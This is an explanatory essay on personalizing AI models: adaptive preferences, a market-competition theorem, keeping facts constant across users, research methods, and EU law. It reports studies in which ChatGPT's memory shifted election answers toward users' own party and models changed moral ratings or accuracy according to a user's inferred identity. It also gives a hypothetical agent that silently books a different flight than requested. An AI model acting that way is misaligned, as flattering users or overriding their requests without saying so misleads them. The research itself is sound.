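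Another reply is that a system can serve someone's interest without overriding their wishes. Khader recommends that an aid worker who suspects adaptive preferences first try to understand them, then discuss them with the people concerned and look for a strategy together. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a similar ideal for AI, the good assistant. It treats a person's preferences as uncertain, respects their autonomy, and helps them make an informed choice when the options are hard to compare. It can also give a person's values priority over an immediate request.

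So when the system infers what is in a user's interest, it should usually add to what the user asked for rather than replace it. It can show the student the selective university and its financial aid alongside the local college, and it can draft the modest salary request with a note on what similar jobs pay. If a woman in Vasanti's earlier position asks how to keep her husband calm, the system should also tell her that abuse is a crime and where she can get help. These responses leave the decisions to the user and are useful even if the system has guessed wrong.

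The case for refusing an instruction is strongest when the harm would fall on someone else, or when the harm is serious and something has impaired the user's judgment, as when a teenager recovering from anorexia asks for a strict diet. An assistant that refuses should do so openly, so that the user can object or look elsewhere. An agent that books a more comfortable flight than the user asked for, without saying so, denies the user that chance, even if it did so for the user's comfort.

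### When providers have aims of their own

The company behind a system may have goals other than serving its user. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) raises this concern about legal scholar Cass Sunstein's proposal to use AI to personalize nudges. Nudges, such as warning labels on sugary food, steer people's choices without forbidding anything. The paper asks who controls the AI and whose agent it is. It also argues that personalizing nudges conflicts with transparency and accountability. Nobody sees all the messages a personalized system sends, so they are harder to scrutinize than a public warning label.

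Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, prove that under certain conditions personalization makes self-interested companies less dangerous, even though it lets them tailor their influence to each person. In their model, several providers each commit to a rule for how their AI will converse with users. Each user picks the provider whose AI helps them most, talks to it and then makes a decision. The providers care about what users decide, as a drug company does when its diagnostic assistant recommends treatments. Each provider can use a different rule for each user in the personalized version of the game, but must use one rule for everybody in the anonymous version.

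The theorem assumes what the paper calls weak market alignment. Let F_ji be how much provider j likes what user i does in the circumstances. The condition has two parts:

- **Separate aims:** provider j's total utility is approximately Σ_i c_ji F_ji plus a constant, so what it wants from one user doesn't depend on what another user does.
- **Coverage:** user i's utility is approximately Σ_j b_ji F_ji plus a constant.

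None of the weights c_ji and b_ji can be negative, and any provider included in a user's sum must give that user some weight. No single provider has to share a user's goals. Suppose one travel assistant aims to maximize its users' comfort and another to minimize their spending. The utility of a user who cares about both is a weighted sum of the two aims. If both assistants instead earned a commission that rose with the ticket price, no such sum could represent a user who wants to save money, and the condition would fail.

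When the condition holds, every user does nearly as well in every equilibrium of the personalized game as with a perfectly aligned provider that knows only what all the providers know. An equilibrium is a situation in which no provider can gain by changing its own rules alone. If the two approximations are off by at most ε_P for providers and ε_U for users, user i falls short of this benchmark by no more than

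2ε_U + 2ε_P Σ_j (b_ji / c_ji)

The sum covers the providers that count in the user's utility.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the traveler gets less than the benchmark. Either assistant could offer this traveler, and nobody else, the rule that a perfectly aligned provider would use, and the traveler would switch to it. Since the traveler's utility is a weighted sum of comfort and savings, the better rule must increase at least one of them. The assistant whose objective includes that one would gain by offering the rule, so the original situation was not an equilibrium. The argument requires personalization because the offer must leave all other users unaffected.

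Without personalization, the market can leave every user uninformed. Suppose two users are each trying to pick the right one of 20 options. A correct pick is worth 1 to the user, a wrong one 0, and not choosing 0.1. Both providers know the right answer. Provider 1 gains 1/3 if user 1 picks correctly and 2/3 if user 2 doesn't choose, and provider 2 has the same preferences with the users swapped. With a single public rule, informing one user informs both, so each provider gets 1/3 if either reveals the answer and 2/3 if neither does. Both therefore stay silent, and each user gets 0.1 instead of 1.

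If the providers can personalize, provider 1 will inform user 1 and provider 2 will inform user 2. Both users then get 1, but each provider gets 1/3, less than if both had stayed silent. Collina and colleagues compare this to a classic result in economics, in which competing firms that can charge each customer a different price drive prices down.

Under a stronger condition, users can also get close to the benchmark with one public rule instead of personalization. The condition is that each provider's utility is a weighted sum of the users' utilities and the providers can reveal everything they know. This guarantee is more fragile because one new user with different interests can break it, whereas new users in the personalized game don't affect the guarantee for existing ones.

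### What the theorem assumes about users and markets

The researchers tested the condition on US opinion surveys, treating demographic groups as users and language models as providers. Weighted mixtures of the models' answers matched each group's answers better than the best single model did, and adding models improved the match. Some groups remained harder to match than others. But the models were not competing for users, and the test measured how closely their answers resembled people's opinions, not what their developers want. Those developers could still share an aim that conflicts with their users' interests, such as selling more expensive products.

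The theorem also assumes that users know how well each provider would serve them and choose the best one. In the model, users learn this by trying different AI systems. Someone who asks for the cheapest flight and gets one for $336 can discover that it isn't the cheapest only by searching elsewhere. Checking medical or financial advice is harder still, because the user may never learn what better advice would have led to. Changing providers also has a drawback, since a new assistant starts without the memories the old one has stored.

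Providers must also keep to the rules they commit to. The paper's justification is that training a new model takes much longer than trying one out. But a company can change a model's instructions or its list of sponsored products overnight, after users have made their choice. The benchmark also includes only information that all the providers share, so it is a low standard if each of them knows something important that the others don't.

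These problems are likely to be worst for people who are already disadvantaged. According to *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026), people with plenty of resources can compare an AI's guidance with advice from family, professionals and institutions, while others may have little support for changing course if the guidance is wrong. If only well-supported users compare providers, only they press providers to improve, and personalization lets a provider improve its service for them alone.

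Competition cannot correct adaptive preferences either. The theorem measures success by the utility that guides each user's choices. If the student who undervalues the selective university compares several assistants, she will pick the one that recommends the local college most reliably, and the others will have a reason to imitate it.

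## What should stay the same for every user

The student who undervalues selective universities will prefer an assistant that agrees with her. A voter may prefer one that praises their candidate, and a patient may prefer one that plays down a diagnosis. A system that maximizes each user's reward will give these answers unless its developer decides that some parts of a response must be the same for every user.

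### Which parts of a response may vary

Style can vary almost freely. If a plumber and an accountant ask how a pension works, one may get a few everyday examples and the other a table. Both can still learn the same things, and nobody else is affected.

It is harder to decide whether emphasis should stay the same for every user. If a soybean farmer and a shop owner each ask how tariffs have affected the country, the farmer's answer could start with export markets and the shop owner's with the cost of imports, the effects that matter most to them. But if the assistant leaves out price rises for someone it takes to be a supporter of the tariffs, the answer would be misleading, even though every sentence might still be true. One test is whether the assistant chose the facts because they bear on the user's situation or because the user would enjoy reading them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists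 "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" among the ways an assistant could steer people, but it supports emphasis that serves a user's own goals. If someone who is saving for a house asks for help resigning tomorrow, the assistant should first mention the savings.

Value judgments may vary more, because no fact settles a question such as "Should I turn down a promotion to look after my father?" Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, adapt advice to a user's answers on a standard questionnaire about 19 values. For each value v they calculate

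s_v = u_v × r_v

u_v is how important the value is to the user, relative to that user's average, and r_v is 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on how relevant the value is to the question. Suppose caring for family and achievement are fully relevant to the promotion, tradition is partly relevant, and a user scores 1.2, −0.4 and 0.8 on them. Weighting these scores by relevance gives 1.2, −0.4 and 0.4. The system then prompts the model to favor caring for family and tradition, the two highest, and to give achievement less weight. In tests with the profiles of 152 real people, this method matched their values better than giving the model their demographic details or all 19 scores.

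If no value is relevant, as with a purely factual question, the system does not change the answer. But many questions involve both values and facts. "Should I vaccinate my daughter?" depends on a parent's values and also on the rate of side effects, and a system that only chooses whether to adjust for values on the question as a whole cannot separate them.

Factual claims should stay the same for every user. If a supporter and an opponent of a mayor both ask whether crime fell last year, they should get the same figure. A man and a woman can get different answers to "Could I be drafted?" because they are asking about different people, but both should get the same answer to "Does the draft apply to women?"

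Effects on third parties also limit how far a model should adapt to its user. In an example from OpenAI, the model should write a roommate advertisement that excludes parents if the user asks, but not one that excludes white people. Either advertisement would please the user who requested it, but an objective based only on that user's preferences leaves out the people the advertisement excludes.

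### The limit as a constraint

Let F(x) be the set of responses to prompt x that no user may receive. The developer then maximizes J(π) subject to

π(y | x, z) = 0 for every response y in F(x) and every user signal z

The set of forbidden responses depends on the prompt but not on the signal, so nothing the system learns about a user can change it. The best policy follows the same formula as before, with the forbidden responses removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up so that they add to one.

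The cost to a user has a simple form. Without the limit, the highest achievable value of reward minus penalty is β log Z(x, z). If the unlimited policy would give a forbidden response with probability q, removing those responses multiplies Z by 1 − q. The user therefore loses

−β log(1 − q)

Suppose a user asks whether the mayor reduced crime, and the possible answers are a false one that flatters the mayor, a short accurate one and a detailed accurate one. A loyal supporter values them at 3, 1 and 0, and a researcher at 0, 1 and 3. With β at 1 and a reference policy that gives each answer equally often, the results are:

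| | Chance of the false answer, no limit | Expected reward, no limit | Expected reward, with limit | Loss in reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | 84% | 2.65 | 0.73 | 1.86 |
| Researcher | 4% | 2.65 | 2.76 | 0.04 |

Almost all of the loss falls on the supporter. The researcher's expected reward rises, but the penalty for moving the policy further from the reference slightly outweighs that gain. These losses are measured by what each user would choose. A supporter who buys a house because of a false crime figure may be worse off for having received the answer they preferred.

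A developer could instead penalize the false answer by subtracting 3 points from its reward. The supporter would then get it 21% of the time, but a more devoted supporter who valued it at 6 would still get it 84% of the time. A strong enough preference can outweigh any fixed penalty, whereas a constraint holds however much the user wants the forbidden response.

Emphasis needs a different constraint, because two accurate answers that emphasize different things may each be acceptable on their own. If s(x, y) measures how far an answer leans toward one political side, the developer can require the average of s to be nearly the same for every user signal. Researchers can't check this from a single conversation, so they have to compare answers across many users.

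### ChatGPT before the 2026 midterms

Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) made such a comparison just before the US midterm elections. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), CITP recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Between October 31 and November 3, a browser extension sent the same questions through each person's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered candidates' positions, the administration's record, local election news and whom to vote for. Participants told the researchers their party, but the researchers did not pass this on to ChatGPT.

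Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, scored the political slant of each answer on a seven-point scale from −3 (most Democratic) to +3 (most Republican). The judges did not know whether memory was on. ChatGPT's answers vary even with memory off, so the researchers used the difference between two memory-off answers as a baseline. Answers with and without memory differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than this baseline, or about 0.1 points on the scale. With memory on, answers also moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the participant's party.

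The judges found that ChatGPT outright recommended how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources, and attribute the shift to what the answers emphasized.

A shift of 0.10 standard deviations is hard to notice. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen answer with memory would favor the user's side more than a randomly chosen answer without it about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if memory had no effect. But over many users, random variation tends to cancel out and a consistent shift remains. In polls that CITP cites, between 8% and 40% of US adults have used AI for election information, depending on how the pollster asks.

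The effect on an election result could still be close to zero, because the shift favors each user's own side. Suppose a million people ask such questions, and the slant stops one in a thousand from voting for the other party. If the users are evenly divided, each party keeps 500 votes and the margin doesn't change. If 60% support one party, that party keeps 600 votes and the other keeps 400, so the larger party has a net gain of 200. A more likely harm is that people on opposite sides read different accounts of the same candidates and have less common ground when they argue.

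Even that harm is uncertain. The audit measured the slant of answers, not what people believed after reading them, and many people who ask about an election have already made up their minds. Some of the shift may also have occurred because memory led ChatGPT to discuss issues that the user cares about and that happen to favor their party. But the comparison may miss some personalization, because a model often has access to the user's name and approximate location even with memory off. CITP calls the results preliminary, and the evidence that memory shifts answers toward the user's own party is weaker than the evidence that it changes their slant at all.

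The shift does conflict with OpenAI's stated policy, unless the users had asked for it. The company promises that personalization in ChatGPT will not override the principle of an objective point of view. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says that, in versions adapted to a particular country, this principle allows changes in language or tone but not in "the substance or balance of facts presented".

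### Moral judgments that follow the user's job

A model may also change its value judgments when the user has said nothing about their values. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (Fourie, Ray and Manicom, 2026) tested this in 12,000 conversations with two small models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In each conversation, the user mentioned one of 20 professions and discussed ordinary work problems for four messages, without taking a moral position. The user then asked the model to rate how wrong an act was from 0 to 100. The ten acts included killing, cheating and breaking the law.

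Both models' ratings of every act depended on the profession. For breaking the law, GPT-4.1 mini's average rating differed by 36 points between the professions it rated most harshly and most leniently, and Gemini's differed by 22. Debt collectors tended to get harsh ratings and community organizers lenient ones. Profession mattered least in Gemini's ratings of killing, which were close to 100 for every profession.

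The models gave quick judgments without reasoning first, so full replies to moral questions might vary less. The researchers also had no neutral condition, because in pilot tests the models inferred a profession even when the user hadn't given one. Fourie and colleagues ask how much variation is acceptable, since people expect a soldier and an office worker to think differently about killing, but a debt collector has not asked for a stricter view of the law. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system at least starts from values that users reported themselves, whereas these models inferred from a user's job what that person would want to hear.

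### Keeping facts constant across groups

The same kind of adaptation can affect accuracy. *TriAlign* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which a model answered 62% of objective questions correctly when the persona was an Obama supporter and 54% when it was a Trump supporter. The paper's method trains a model to adapt its style to different social groups while giving every group the same correct answers.

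During training, eight copies of the model answer the same question for users from eight groups. They then see feedback on where their answers conflict and may revise them, for up to four rounds. The reward for the answer to group i is

r_i = truth_i + λ_pref × style_i − λ_cons × |truth_i − average truth across groups|

The first term rewards a correct answer, the second rewards a suitable style, and the third penalizes a group's answer for being more or less accurate than the average. If R_i is group i's total reward over the rounds, with later rounds discounted, the training maximizes the average over groups of

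R_i + λ_NSW × log(R_i + ε)

where ε is a small constant. The logarithm comes from Nash welfare and gives more weight to groups that are doing badly. Raising a group's total from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.41 to the logarithm, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.12.

A weakness of the consistency penalty is that it is zero when every group gets the same wrong answer. Suppose a correct answer has a truth score of 1, a wrong one has a score of 0, and seven of the eight groups get wrong answers. With equal style scores, a correct answer to the eighth group adds 1 − 0.875 λ_cons to the eighth copy's reward, while another wrong answer adds 0. If λ_cons were above about 1.14, the eighth copy would get more reward for a wrong answer than for a correct one. The penalty is therefore safe only if the reward for truth outweighs it.

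The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters, Qwen3-4B, and tested it with prompts that stated the style the user wanted. The gap in the table is the difference in percentage points between average accuracy and accuracy for the worst-served group:

| Test | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after | Gap, before | Gap, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME25) | 32.8% | 46.7% | 6.1 | 3.3 |
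| Social bias (StereoSet) | 31.7% | 78.8% | 10.0 | 1.5 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 75.2% | 83.1% | 8.1 | 7.4 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 73.0% | 85.3% | 1.1 | 0.8 |

TriAlign raised accuracy on all four tests and slightly improved the match with the requested style. It barely changed the gap between groups on general knowledge, while a method that only adds an instruction to the prompt reduced that gap to 2.6 points. But the worst-served group still did slightly better under TriAlign, with 75.7% correct compared with 74.3% under the other method, because accuracy was higher overall. When the prompt did not state a style, TriAlign reduced the gap on every test, including from 5.2 points to 0.5 on general knowledge.

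A simpler approach is to write an answer without looking at the user's profile and then adapt its style. On the mathematics test, this got 48.2% of answers right, slightly more than TriAlign, but its answers matched the requested style only 18% of the time, compared with 70% for TriAlign. It also can't guarantee that every user gets the same facts if the second step can still alter them.

Language models generated all the users, and GPT-4o both assigned each group a preferred style and judged whether the answers matched it. The mathematics test has only 30 questions, so the reduction in its gap amounts to about one question. Nguyen and colleagues also class StereoSet as an objective task, although what counts as a social bias is partly a value judgment. A developer who wants to give every user the same facts therefore first has to decide which questions are factual.

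### Personalization within bounds

That decision gives a lot of power to whoever makes it. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, propose dividing that power among three tiers. The first contains restrictions that follow from national or international law, such as a ban on terrorist content, which the model's provider must implement. The second contains rules chosen by the provider or by a company that builds a product on the model. In the third, users choose what they want. A later tier can never override an earlier one.

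The rules can be restrictions or requirements. A company might forbid hate speech, or require the model to present several viewpoints on whether to legalize cannabis. In the notation above, the forbidden set F(x) includes every response that fails to meet a requirement. Kirk and colleagues suggest that models should mostly refuse requests that break a first-tier rule, but a warning or an offer of support may be enough for the second tier.

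One objection is that such bounds impose the majority's values. Laws usually reflect what a majority or a government wants, and the first tier varies by country. If a government banned criticism of its leaders, the framework would remove that criticism from everyone's answers, including those of the minority who most wanted it. OpenAI promises that ChatGPT will tell users what type of information it has left out for legal reasons and why, but users would still have to find that information elsewhere.

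Another objection is that Kirk and colleagues criticize technology providers for prescribing inherently subjective values, yet their second tier lets providers do so. A restriction set by the maker of a popular model also applies to every product built on it, so switching products may not help a user who objects to it.

A system without explicit bounds would not be neutral either. Kirk and colleagues argue that ordinary training already personalizes a model, in effect, to a small group of paid raters, which they call the "tyranny of the crowdworker". The objections are strong for value judgments, on which reasonable people disagree, and this is a reason to leave most of those to the user. They are weaker for factual claims, where the standard is evidence rather than popularity, and for serious harm to third parties, who did not agree to be harmed for the sake of someone else's preferences.

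### Who sets the limits now

OpenAI ranks its rules by who can override them. Nobody can override the highest level, and only OpenAI can change the next. The lower levels are defaults, which developers or users can change by explicit instruction, and guidelines, which even hints such as a user's history can override. In OpenAI's own consumer products, personalization should never override anything above a guideline. Answering from an objective point of view is a user-level default, so a user can ask for a one-sided argument, but ChatGPT should not infer from past chats that someone wants one. OpenAI also instructs its models not to change the facts in an answer because of how a user phrases the question.

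These rules don't specify how long an explicit request lasts. In one of OpenAI's examples, a frustrated user doesn't want to hear both sides. The assistant agrees to use the user's perspective for the rest of the conversation and offers to do the same in future ones if asked. A single request could therefore shape the political information a person receives for years. The rules are also looser outside OpenAI's own products. A developer can instruct a model to argue against affirmative action, and the chatbot's users may not know. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, updates in December 2025 and August 2026 dealt mainly with teenagers and with questions that rest on false premises.

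Anthropic treats Claude's constitution as the final authority over its other guidance for Claude, but acknowledges that Claude's behavior may not always match it. Businesses that build on Claude can adjust its defaults within limits set by Anthropic, and users can adjust them within limits set by those businesses. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested political questions. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* presents the criticism that it is unclear what sources Anthropic's guidelines draw on and how they rank against one another. An unclear ranking would make it hard to tell which guideline prevails when two conflict over how far to adapt to a user.

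European data-protection law regulates the use of personal information more than the content of answers. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, interests or economic situation. Much of what an assistant does with its memory fits this definition. Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveal political opinions, religion or health, with exceptions such as explicit consent. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this protection can cover data that reveal a sensitive trait only indirectly.

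Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan is a clear example, but the text does not specify whether giving a slanted answer about a candidate or recommending a more expensive flight to a wealthier user also counts. Kirk and colleagues add that it is unclear how users could enforce their right to have data erased once a model has learned from it.

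Anti-discrimination law covers differences in how a provider treats people, but only for certain traits. EU directives from 2000 and 2004 prohibit discrimination by ethnic origin and by sex in the supply of goods and services. They also cover neutral practices that put one group at a particular disadvantage without a good justification. Giving worse answers to people who write in imperfect English might be such a practice. Neither directive covers political party or wealth. The 2004 directive, on sex discrimination, exempts the content of media and advertising, and it was written long before chatbots raised the question of whether their answers are a service or media content. In the United States, federal anti-discrimination laws mostly apply to particular areas such as jobs, housing and credit, so general advice from a chatbot may fall outside them.
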